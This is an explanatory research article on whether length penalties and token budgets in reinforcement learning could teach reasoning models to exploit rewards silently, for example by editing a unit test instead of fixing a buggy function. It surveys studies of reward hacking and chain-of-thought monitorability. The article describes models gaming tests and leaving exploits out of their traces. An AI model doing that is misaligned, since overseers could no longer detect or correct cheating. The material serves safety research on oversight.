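# Do length penalties and token budgets teach models to exploit rewards without writing it down?

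## What is a silent exploit, and why might the length of reasoning matter?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. It often describes the trick plainly in its trace, which helps researchers catch it easily and gives them some idea of why the model did it. But generating traces takes time and money, so developers also train models to write shorter ones. It is an open question whether this training removes the description of the trick without removing the trick itself.

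Suppose a model is told to make a repository's tests pass and can edit any file, including the test file. The repository contains a function, `median`, with a bug. Given a list of even length, it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. A unit test (a short program that checks one piece of behaviour) expects `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` to return 2.5, but the function returns 3, so the test fails. The model can make the test pass by fixing the function or by changing the 2.5 in the test to 3.

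| Rollout | What the model writes first | What it edits | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works out that a list of even length needs the average of its two middle values | The function | Passes |
| B | Notes that the function returns 3, and that changing the expected value is quicker than finding the bug | The test | Passes |
| C | "Edit file, run tests." | The test | Passes |

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, consisting of the trace, actions and answer. Rollout A is honest work. Rollouts B and C make the same dishonest edit, and the only difference is that B's trace contains the reasoning behind it.

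The function is invented, but the situation is common. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a model had to make all the unit tests pass in a half-finished repository, and in one trace it openly planned to skip every test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of multi-file tasks and 2.9% of a set of shorter puzzles. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that recognised the test's exact input or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

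### How training comes to favour the edit

A, B and C all earn the same reward because it is an outcome reward, which a program computes from the result alone. For example, a pass might earn 1 and a failure 0. The reward doesn't depend on the trace or on which file the model changed.

In a widely used family of training methods, a reward counts only by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and each rollout gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use the simplest version, the reward minus the group average:

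advantage of rollout *i* = R*ᵢ* − (R₁ + … + R*_G*) / G

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the best-known method of this kind, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *RePO* (2025) sets out. Put A, B and C in a group with a rollout D that fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.75. A, B and C each get an advantage of +0.25, and D gets −0.75. Training then pushes up the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in A, B and C, and pushes down those in D. That includes the tokens of the traces, even though the reward took no account of them. If D had passed too, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

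So training reinforces editing the test exactly as much as repairing the function. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets high reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. An exploit is any particular way of doing this, such as changing the 2.5 to a 3.

### What counts as silent

Rollout C is a silent exploit, meaning an exploit that no written reasoning in the rollout reveals. Anyone who opens the test file afterwards can still see the changed number. Spotting an exploit this way is easy with a one-character edit but hard with thousands of lines of code, which is why the reasoning trace matters. OpenAI used a second model to monitor a model's work for misbehaviour, and found the monitor far more effective when it could read the reasoning traces as well as the actions.

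A false innocent account is a different problem. In a version of C, for example, the model might write three paragraphs about averaging the middle values and then edit the test anyway. OpenAI got something close to this by lowering a model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace. In one trace from that run, the model tries to work out where a counter goes wrong, then replaces the failing check with a command that does nothing.

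Yan and Hewitt got innocent-looking traces without penalising the traces. They asked models to stay within a word limit and rewarded them for exceeding it. The outputs were up to three times the limit, but in their traces the models mostly discussed how to stay within it. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likens this sort of text to a defence attorney's case for a conclusion already reached by other means. That comparison implies more intent than is needed to explain the word-limit result. Yan and Hewitt's simpler explanation is that the model reasons about whatever the prompt mentions, while its outputs drift towards whatever earns reward.

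The difference matters for length because a cover story takes tokens to write, so pressure to be brief gives a model no reason to write one. If that pressure does make traces worse, they should look more like C than like three misleading paragraphs.

Some traces are too garbled to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, produced output that was hard to read and mixed languages. A model could write out an exploit in full in such a trace and nobody would be able to follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters). Garbling makes a trace less legible, but an exploit is silent only when the trace lacks coverage.

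A stronger monitor cannot recover text that the model never wrote, though it may be able to decode garbled text. When Yan and Hewitt replaced a weak monitor with a stronger one, average scores rose by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains came where the traces contained something useful, such as a draft of the code. In some of their coding runs, the traces had shrunk to phrases like "Output code", which give a monitor very little to evaluate.

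### Disclosure, faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers grade traces in several ways, and a good grade on one measure does not guarantee a good grade on the next.

Disclosure is the narrowest of these properties. A trace has it if it states that a hint or an exploit shaped the answer. Trace B does this, but trace C does not.

Faithfulness is how well the reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. The text alone is not enough to determine faithfulness, so each study measures a proxy. For example, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reading a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

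Monitorability is how accurately a monitor reading the model's output can predict a given property of its behaviour, such as whether it tampered with the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so one monitor can predict the property from a trace that is useless to another.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes an invented trace that shows how disclosure, faithfulness and monitorability can differ. A model is given a maths problem that it cannot solve, along with a clue reading "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It tries the problem and fails. It then recalls a dream about multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The trace does not disclose the clue and offers a dream in its place. It is unfaithful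 under METR's strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, but faithful under a relaxed one, which requires only that every major step of the reasoning appear, because it includes both calculations. It is also highly monitorable, because nobody could read it and believe that the model had solved the problem.

METR found much the same with real traces. It gave its detector the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. The set-up probably made detection easier, because the models had failed these problems in all ten unaided attempts, and a correct answer with no derivation stands out. A coding exploit doesn't necessarily leave such an obvious gap in the reasoning.

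A monitor can also misjudge reasoning that reflects the model's internal computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had models analyse code for security flaws. Disabling an internal signal linked to spotting a flaw changed one model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen signals. This is modest evidence that the model's stated reasoning was tied to its internal computation, and they do not claim that it establishes faithfulness. Yet a jury of three language models graded that model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even though it had both the trace and the reference answer. Marking every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

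Researchers still disagree about how much a missing disclosure proves. Many studies use a hint test, which adds a clue to a question and checks whether a model that follows the clue admits it. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete, since any trace compresses a great deal of computation into a few sentences. This is a fair point, and rollout C illustrates it: "Edit file, run tests" is a true description of what the model did. But oversight requires a trace that helps a monitor work out whether the model cheated, and this one doesn't.

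### Two claims about length

Length pressure is anything in training that favours shorter rollouts, whether or not a developer intended it. Suppose all four rollouts in the group pass, but the reward now falls slightly as a rollout gets longer. If A is 400 tokens long, B is 80 and C is 10, they no longer tie. C scores higher than B, which uses the same exploit but is longer, and B scores higher than A, which does the work honestly but is longer still.

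People tend to run these two effects together, but they are separate claims and need separate tests:

- Length pressure removes the written reasoning about an exploit (C displaces B).
- Length pressure makes exploits more frequent (B and C displace A).

Under a length penalty, a model might exploit its tests as often as before but stop writing about it, or it might exploit them more often and describe every case. Counting flagged traces can't show whether the model's exploitation changed or only its descriptions. Suppose a monitor that reads only traces flags 30 rollouts in 100 before the penalty and 10 in 100 afterwards. The model might now exploit the tests in 10 rollouts and describe each case, or it might still exploit them in 30 and not mention it in 20. An experimenter needs to detect exploits without relying on the trace, for example by comparing the test file before and after each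 rollout.

The token counts above are made up to produce that ordering, and real tasks may not follow it, since an honest fix is sometimes shorter than a cheat. More importantly, the model may need the words in B. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks where a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed from tasks where it merely tends to. In the first kind of task, a model that cut its trace would lose its reward. Changing a 2.5 to a 3 looks like the second kind. A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argues that simple reward hacks are also of this kind, because a model can work them out within a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. Similarly, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal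 hacks that take many steps to plan and frequently carry out direct ones without mentioning them. The first claim is therefore most plausible for simple exploits that the model already knows.

Length penalties and token budgets could plausibly teach models to exploit rewards without writing it down, but this has not been shown. Korbak and colleagues list a length penalty among the things that might make a model skip important reasoning steps, and OpenAI notes that limits on thinking tokens give models an incentive to reason less. Both statements are about incentives, and at least one experiment found the opposite effect. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* starts from the same concern but reports that faithfulness on a hint test rose after training with a penalty.

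### Reading motives from traces

The answer matters most to people who use traces to judge a model's goals as well as its actions. Rollout B, for example, shows that the model knew there was a bug and chose the quicker route to a pass. Korbak and colleagues value traces partly because they may reveal a model's goals early, even before it does anything wrong.

Rollout C offers no such view, and it is easy to misread. A researcher who counts admissions will see fewer of them as C displaces B, and may conclude that the model has become less inclined to cheat. A researcher who finds the altered test beside a nearly empty trace may conclude that the model was hiding something. That conclusion had some basis in OpenAI's experiment with penalised traces, because training had punished the model for writing down its intentions. Under a length penalty, C can score higher simply because it is shorter.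 The sentence about the test disappears for the same reason that a repeated sum does, even if the model isn't trying to conceal anything.

The text of C is identical in all these cases. Korbak and colleagues caution that when a task does not require written reasoning, a benign-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. If length pressure turns B into C, the same caution applies to any before-and-after comparison. A developer who shortens a model's traces and then sees fewer admissions of cheating could not tell from the traces alone whether the model was also cheating less.

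## How does training press models to reason in fewer tokens?

Developers shorten reasoning mainly to save money and time. A language model refers back to all earlier tokens whenever it generates a new one, so long traces are disproportionately expensive. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) note that part of the computation grows with the square of the length. They warn that even a large company may have to run a reasoning model at a loss to match a competitor. Long traces also make users wait longer for answers.

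Some long reasoning is unnecessary. Researchers call it overthinking when a model writes a long trace on an easy question. Arora and Zanette asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "How much is 1+1?" It wrote more than a page before settling on the answer. After their training, it needed only a few tokens. Little is lost by cutting that page, but a reward that counts tokens penalizes sentences that a monitor could use just as it penalizes pointless checks.

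### Which rollouts lose reward for being long

Developers can bring length into training in several ways, which affect different rollouts.

| Form of pressure | Rule | Rollouts it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on correct rollouts | A correct answer earns less as the rollout gets longer, and a wrong one earns 0 at any length | Correct ones |
| Penalty on all rollouts | Every token costs a little reward, whatever the answer | All |
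| Target length | Reward falls as the rollout moves away from a set number of tokens | Those that are too long, and often those that are too short |
| Hard cap | A rollout that reaches the cap without finishing fails | Those that overrun |
| Effort levels | The user picks a level, and the developer trains the model to reason for longer at some levels than at others | Depends on the rule behind each level |

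Arora and Zanette penalise only correct rollouts. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, the experiment mentioned earlier, reused their reward in 2026:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (len − μ) / s

- R is the reward for one rollout.
- accuracy is 1 if the grader accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- len is the number of tokens in the rollout, counting both the trace and the answer.
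- μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct rollouts for the same problem.
- z is therefore the rollout's standardised length. A z of 1 means one standard deviation longer than the average correct rollout.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any z into a number between 0 and 1. An average length gives 0.5.
- α sets the strength of the penalty. It can be anything from 0, which removes the penalty, up to but not including 1.

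Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times with α at 0.4. Three rollouts are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the other is wrong. The correct rollouts have z values of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so they earn 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69. The wrong one earns 0. No correct rollout can earn less than 1 − α, which is 0.6 here, so a long correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. The penalty compares lengths within a problem, so the model isn't penalised more on a hard problem, which needs a long trace, than on an easy one.

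When every rollout in a group is correct, the model would learn nothing without the penalty. With it, the model learns only to prefer shorter rollouts. If the example had no wrong rollout, the average reward would be 0.80 and the advantages would be +0.11, 0 and −0.11. Training would then make the longest rollout less likely even though its answer is right. As a model gets better at its training tasks, more of its groups will contain only correct rollouts.

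Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every rollout is correct, the rewards differ only through the penalty. Halving α then halves both the differences from the mean reward and the standard deviation, so α cancels out. The shortest rollout in the example gets a normalised advantage of 1.22 whether α is 0.4 or 0.05. Arora and Zanette derive a similar result for rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, where the shortest rollout gets √3 for any α. When they tried normalising, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left the division out. A developer who adds a length penalty with a small α to standard GRPO could easily apply a much harsher penalty than α suggests.

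The method worked well without normalisation. Arora and Zanette trained the 7B model on 3,200 maths problems. At an α of 0.1, its average length on MATH, a standard set of maths problems, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. At an α of 0.2, it used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems than a model trained without a penalty, and 22% fewer on problems from AIME, a hard school competition. Training took only 100 steps, so a developer can change a model's traces a great deal with little training.

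### Penalties on wrong answers, targets and caps

The simplest alternative is to subtract a small amount from the reward for every token, whether or not the answer is correct. At 0.0001 per token, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1. When a problem is so hard that every rollout fails, Arora and Zanette's reward is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing. With a per-token penalty, the shortest failure gets the highest advantage, which trains the model to fail in fewer tokens.

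*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a separate controller to manage a model's reasoning within a budget. It warns that a plain penalty for exceeding the budget rewards the controller for stopping on unsolved questions, so its reward also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

Other methods set a target length. *BudgetThinker* (2025) penalises a response for missing its token budget in either direction, but much more for overshooting. The budget shrinks in stages, and training ends with a mixture of budgets so that the model can still write at the longer lengths. In *SelfBudgeter* (2025), the model estimates its own budget. A correct response should land near that estimate, while a wrong one earns more if it is longer, on the theory that further analysis might have led to the right answer. A target can therefore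 lengthen some traces and shorten others, and the average length may not show either change.

Under a hard cap of 4,000 tokens, correct rollouts of 400 and 3,900 tokens earn the same reward. But the length of a model's reasoning varies between attempts, so a model that usually needs 3,900 tokens will sometimes run out before it answers, and training will favour its shorter attempts.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) strengthens the pressure from a token cap by giving the model several problems with one shared budget. Any problem that the model hasn't finished when the tokens run out scores zero. Suppose that out of five problems, a wordy rollout finishes two and a concise one finishes four. If both are equally accurate on the first two, and the model has an even chance on each of the two extra problems, the concise rollout earns (0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.2 more on average. Unlike a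 per-token penalty, which lowers the reward for every additional sentence, the shared budget lowers it only when extra reasoning keeps the model from finishing another problem. The model can therefore still gain by thinking longer about a problem that needs it.

A developer could use any of these rules to train the effort levels offered in a finished product. *ORBIT* (2026) trains a model under several context limits, then distils the results into a single model, which learns to imitate the separately trained ones. The prompt selects the mode, so a user who switches such a model from high effort to low gets behaviour that it learned under a tighter limit.

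### Pressure that nobody intended

Some pressure to reason briefly exists even when the reward doesn't depend on length. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and training software usually caps each rollout at or below that limit. A rollout that reaches the cap before giving an answer typically fails like any wrong answer, so the cap acts as a hard limit on reasoning length even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

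How much a token limit matters depends on the task. Arora and Zanette allowed about 32,000 tokens in training. The 7B model averaged about 4,000 tokens on MATH, so the limit would rarely have mattered there. It averaged about 14,000 on AIME, where more attempts would have come close to the limit. In coding tasks, files and test output may take up part of the same window, leaving less room for reasoning.

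A subtler pressure comes from the arithmetic of GRPO. The original algorithm divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so that every token gets a weight of

advantage / number of tokens in the rollout

Suppose two correct rollouts, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each have an advantage of +0.5. Each token gets a weight of 0.005 in the short rollout and 0.0005 in the long one, so training reinforces the short rollout's tokens ten times as strongly even though both earned the same reward. If both rollouts were wrong and had an advantage of −0.5, training would push down the short one's tokens ten times as strongly, so the model drifts towards longer wrong rollouts.

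Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying why responses grow during training. They argue that some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many researchers had taken as a sign of developing reasoning skill, may come from the division by length, especially in wrong answers. When they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer. They also checked several popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm, and all of them divided by length too, although the PPO formula doesn't call for it.

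*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the bias leads to shorter responses when accuracy is high and longer ones when accuracy is low. It describes the net effect as minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that works with whole responses instead of single tokens. Liu and colleagues consider the effect in GRPO more serious than this, and its size probably varies between training runs. Still, once a model has learned to pass most of its tasks, the bias favours shorter responses.

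This may have affected one of Arora and Zanette's results. Their models' responses got shorter on MATH and AIME even with α at 0. They suggest this happened because the models had never gone through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. If their code divided by length, easy problems would have produced the same shortening.

Newer algorithms handle length differently. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes how DAPO, a successor to GRPO, gives every token the same weight regardless of which response it belongs to. Anyone comparing training with and without a length penalty needs to know which algorithm was used, because the algorithm itself can put pressure on length even without a penalty.

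### What developers disclose

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has described how it trained several generations of them to give shorter responses. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists a length penalty among its methods for turning a model that reasons at length into one that reasons briefly. Six months later, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) described a token budget for each response that varied by type of task. Training cut off and penalized any response that went over budget. Moonshot AI's reason was that reinforcement learning makes responses much longer, and that outside reasoning tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the cost. The report's description of the budget gives no figures for its size or for the penalty.

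The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that models trained under fixed token budgets often failed to use extra tokens later, and kept to truncated reasoning on problems that needed more. Moonshot AI calls this "length-overfitting". The finding suggests that a budget's effects can persist after it is lifted, so a developer may not restore fuller traces simply by allowing more tokens.

Moonshot AI's remedy, called Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one, the model can write up to the maximum length and earns the ordinary reward. In the other, a correct answer that exceeds the problem's token budget earns nothing if the model's average accuracy on that problem is above a threshold. The budget for each problem is based on the lengths of the model's correct responses at the start of training. If the developer set it at the median, for example, about half of those responses would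 have exceeded it.

Moonshot AI tried Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and cut its output by 25–30% with little change in performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. A developer would hope to lose those tokens, but the published results cover only length and benchmark performance, with no test of whether the model still described its shortcuts.

Moonshot AI also trains its latest model, Kimi K3, at several levels of effort. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning across "multiple reasoning-effort levels", and users can choose low, high or max effort, with max as the default, according to Kimi's developer guide. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a secondary account, the company trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three domains, and distilled them into one.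 If so, a finding that K3's traces are informative at max effort may not hold at low effort.

Much less is public about closed models. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* compares against GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort and Gemini 3 Pro at a "high" reasoning level, so OpenAI and Google offer some control over reasoning. Readers can't tell from a setting's name how the developer trained it. Low effort could come from a length penalty, a cap or training on short examples, and these could have different effects on what the model leaves out of its reasoning. Reports on open-weight models are also often vague about what pressure training put on the reasoning trace.

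Some training encourages longer reasoning. For tasks that a program couldn't check, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained its 2025 model MiniMax-M1 with a reward model, a second neural network that scores responses. The reward model gave long traces higher scores, so MiniMax-M1 learned to write longer ones. MiniMax had to keep watching for this during training and recalibrating the reward model.

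### What counts as correct

Arora and Zanette's formula sets accuracy to 1 whenever the grader marks an answer correct, so an exploit that passes the grader earns the same reward as an honest solution of the same length. A penalty that applies only to rollouts graded correct therefore applies to successful exploits too.

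## How could length pressure remove the reasoning behind a familiar exploit?

Under a length penalty, a model that cheats can raise its reward by cheating in fewer words. The argument that this would make exploits silent has four steps:

1. The model finds an exploit by reasoning about the task, and its trace describes the exploit.
2. The exploit keeps earning reward, until the model is likely to use it as soon as it has read the prompt.
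3. The model can then pass without writing the reasoning.
4. A length penalty gives more reward to rollouts that leave the reasoning out, so training makes them more common.

After the first three steps in the `median` example, a model could produce either rollout B, which explains that changing the test is quicker, or rollout C, whose trace reads "Edit file, run tests." Step 4, the only step that involves length, then favours C.

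### How an exploit becomes familiar

Step 2 needs some explaining, because the model first learns the exploit with the reasoning already in its context. The chance that it exploits a task is

P(exploit | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(exploit | prompt, trace)

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, break down a model's output in this way. At first, the exploit is likely only after a trace that describes it. When such a rollout earns reward, training makes the edit more likely in that context, with the reasoning present. It doesn't follow that the edit also becomes more likely after an empty trace. For that, the model has to generalise from the prompt and the reasoning together to the prompt alone.

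Length pressure can probably remove the reasoning most easily when one trick works on every task. In *Steering RL Training*, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, could earn reward either by solving a programming problem or by overwriting `run_tests()`, the function that checked its solution. In every training run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 steps, and then did so 79% of the time. The same few lines work on any problem, so the model doesn't need to work them out again.

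*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang et al., 2026) gives some support for step 3. Its method for detecting exploits relies on the idea that a model taking a shortcut can earn a high reward with only a small fraction of its trace. If so, the model could pass without most of what it writes.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed models through the early steps in more detail. They trained an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on competition problems. The reward was the share of tests it passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. For example, a solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything. They also ran its solutions on a complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, to see which ones worked. The model's pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests,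 it peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%.

Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues also showed the model finished solutions and asked it whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole explained any difference. Two other language models scored its replies. The model could judge correctness from about step 27, predict the test results from about step 47 and explain loopholes from about step 103. Beigi and colleagues call the combined ability PRIME, after the paper's title. Sustained exploitation, defined as exploits in at least a quarter of rollouts at two evaluations in a row, began only at about step 164.

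The model kept this ability after it stopped exploiting. At about training step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Exploitation fell from 40% of rollouts to 3%, but the PRIME score barely moved. After 80 steps they switched the reward back, and sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This is what step 2 predicts, since a model that has already learned an exploit doesn't have to discover it again.

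The model also seemed to understand more about loopholes than it wrote. About a third of the understanding it showed when questioned was missing from its traces. A direct question can prompt a model to work out something it hadn't considered during the task, so this gap may overstate how much it left out. But its internal activations, recorded before it began to reply, already predicted how well it would explain a loophole. Removing the activation patterns linked to PRIME cut exploitation by 26 percentage points and hardly changed coding accuracy on a separate measure. The model already had a finished solution when these activations were recorded, and recognising an exploit in a solution is easier than devising one from the task alone.

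The argument is complicated by one result, which is that the model acknowledged the exploit more openly with practice. In one example from step 40, it presented the always-equal object as a legitimate way to match the expected output. By step 140, it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. When Beigi and colleagues had the model assess a fixed set of exploits, the share of its reasoning that acknowledged a wrong solution rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200. Familiarity alone evidently doesn't stop the model from writing down its reasoning about an exploit, so if that reasoning disappears, something else must have removed it.

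Beigi and colleagues did not test length pressure. Their prompts also asked for written reasoning throughout, so the study can't show whether the model could have used the exploits without writing out its reasoning.

### What the penalty adds

Suppose four rollouts on the `median` task all pass by changing the test. Two contain the reasoning and are 300 tokens long, while the other two omit it and are 100 tokens long. The reward is Arora and Zanette's, with α = 0.4. The average length is 200 tokens and the standard deviation is 100, so each rollout is one standard deviation above or below the average.

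| Rollouts | Tokens | z | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the reasoning | 300 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Two without it | 100 | −1 | 0.89 | +0.12 | 0 |

Arora and Zanette compare each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. For a 300-token rollout, the other three average (0.71 + 0.89 + 0.89) / 3 = 0.83, which gives an advantage of 0.71 − 0.83 = −0.12. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) uses the same reward and comparison with values of α up to 1.0. At α = 1.0, the advantages here would be −0.31 and +0.31.

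Without the penalty, the model would learn nothing from this group. With it, the model learns to cheat in fewer tokens.

The effect can occur even when some rollouts fail. If half of the passing rollouts contain the reasoning, the passing rollouts earn 0.80 on average. The ones with the reasoning earn 0.71, so they fall below the average for the whole group once more than about 88% of its rollouts pass. Below that pass rate, training reinforces both versions of the exploit, but the silent one more. Early in training, a length penalty could therefore help spread the version with written reasoning, then discourage it later, when the exploit works nearly every time.

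*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem for honest answers. When 15 of the 16 responses in a group are correct, a longer-than-average correct response can get a negative advantage. A reliable exploit would produce many groups like this, even on tasks the model can't solve.

Some penalties would make this worse. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a length penalty that grows with the number of correct rollouts in the group, on the assumption that easy questions need less reasoning. But when a model reliably exploits a task, its rollouts are scored as correct, so the task counts as easy however hard it really is. The penalty for long traces would therefore be largest on the tasks where the model cheats most reliably.

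Standardising the lengths also keeps the length pressure from weakening as traces get shorter. Suppose the rollouts with the reasoning shrink to 120 tokens while those without it stay at 100. The average is now 110 and the standard deviation is 10, so z is still 1 or −1. The rewards and advantages are the same as before, although the gap in length has fallen from 200 tokens to 20.

Under a flat penalty of 0.0001 per token, by contrast, the 200-token gap would reduce the reward by 0.02 and the 20-token gap by only 0.002. *LEAD* (2026) shows that in a group of correct rollouts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the flat penalty back into a standardised one, so this difference disappears.

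### What the argument needs

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI predict something close to step 4. They write that, in principle, length penalties should lead a model to suppress any written information it doesn't need to reach its answer. They tracked monitorability through the training of two OpenAI models and found no lasting decline, but neither run isolates the effect of a length penalty.

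Anwar and colleagues give a similar reason to expect a loss. The reward shapes a trace to help produce a high-scoring output, so nothing in the reward protects information that only a monitor needs. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, with a length penalty for 200 steps. A language model then graded the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. The average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader set of exam questions. These drops are modest and come from ordinary questions, so they show that the traces lost some reasoning, but not that they lost admissions of cheating.

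For an exploit to become silent in this way, three further things have to be true.

**The model must already exploit the reward silently in some responses**, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. Arora and Zanette sampled 256 responses per training step, eight for each of 32 prompts. If every prompt offered an exploit and 1% of responses used it without writing down the reasoning, each step would include two or three silent examples. A rare silent response also gets a large boost. In a group of eight passing responses, if the silent one has 100 tokens and the seven that include the reasoning have 300 each, the silent one gets an advantage of +0.21 and the others get −0.03 each.

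Silent exploits seem to occur without any length penalty. Yan and Hewitt used none, and their monitor flagged only 18% of the rollouts in which a model exploited its reward. But some of the unflagged traces discussed the stated task at length. A length penalty would penalise those too, so it favours a silent exploit only if the rollout is also short.

**The model must be able to carry out the exploit without writing out the steps.** In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks with known exploits and had them respond without reasoning. The models could almost always come up with the exploit, but they did not usually use it unprompted.

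Golechha and colleagues explain that if a model needs to reason to find an exploit, rewarding the exploit also rewards the reasoning that describes it. If the model can find the exploit without reasoning, the reasoning adds no reward, and even weak pressure from elsewhere in training can change it. They studied pressure from a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version. A length penalty could apply similar pressure, but always towards less text.

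**The omitted reasoning must not be useful elsewhere.** A model uses the same weights for every task, and working out why a test fails helps when it has to fix the function honestly. If it stopped doing this everywhere, it would lose reward on those tasks. The reasoning can also help later in the same rollout. For example, if the model notes that it changed one expected value, it may avoid a contradiction when it reaches a second test of the same function. To drop only the useless reasoning, the model would have to recognise from the prompt which tasks offer the exploit, which is easy if every task in one training environment has the same loophole and harder if loopholes appear unpredictably.

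### Why longer exploits should stay visible for longer

Leaving out the reasoning saves tokens but may also cause the exploit to fail. Suppose the exploit always passes when the model writes out its reasoning, and passes with probability *p* when it doesn't. With the rewards from the example, the exploit earns 0.89 × *p* on average without written reasoning and 0.71 with it. Leaving out the reasoning therefore earns more only if *p* is above about 0.79. At an α of 0.1, the rewards would be 0.97 and 0.93, and *p* would have to be above about 0.95. A stronger penalty can therefore favor leaving out the reasoning even when the exploit is less reliable without it.

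These thresholds shift with the mix of lengths in the group, but they never fall below 1 − α. Every correct rollout earns between 1 − α and 1, so if *p* is below 1 − α, the silent version earns less on average however short it is.

Changing a 2.5 to a 3 takes one step. Another exploit might require the model to find the grading code, work out which file it imports and write a replacement, and the exploit would fail if any step went wrong. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time without writing anything down, the one-step exploit passes 90% of the time and the three-step exploit 73%. With α at 0.4, the model earns more reward on average if it skips written reasoning for the one-step exploit but writes it out for the three-step one.

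Practice could change this. If the model's success rate on each step rises to 95%, the three-step exploit succeeds 86% of the time, and the model earns more reward by leaving out the reasoning there too. Length pressure should therefore take longer to remove the reasoning behind a complicated exploit, but it could still do so eventually. A model might also keep the part of the reasoning that it needs, such as which file to replace, and drop the sentence about why.

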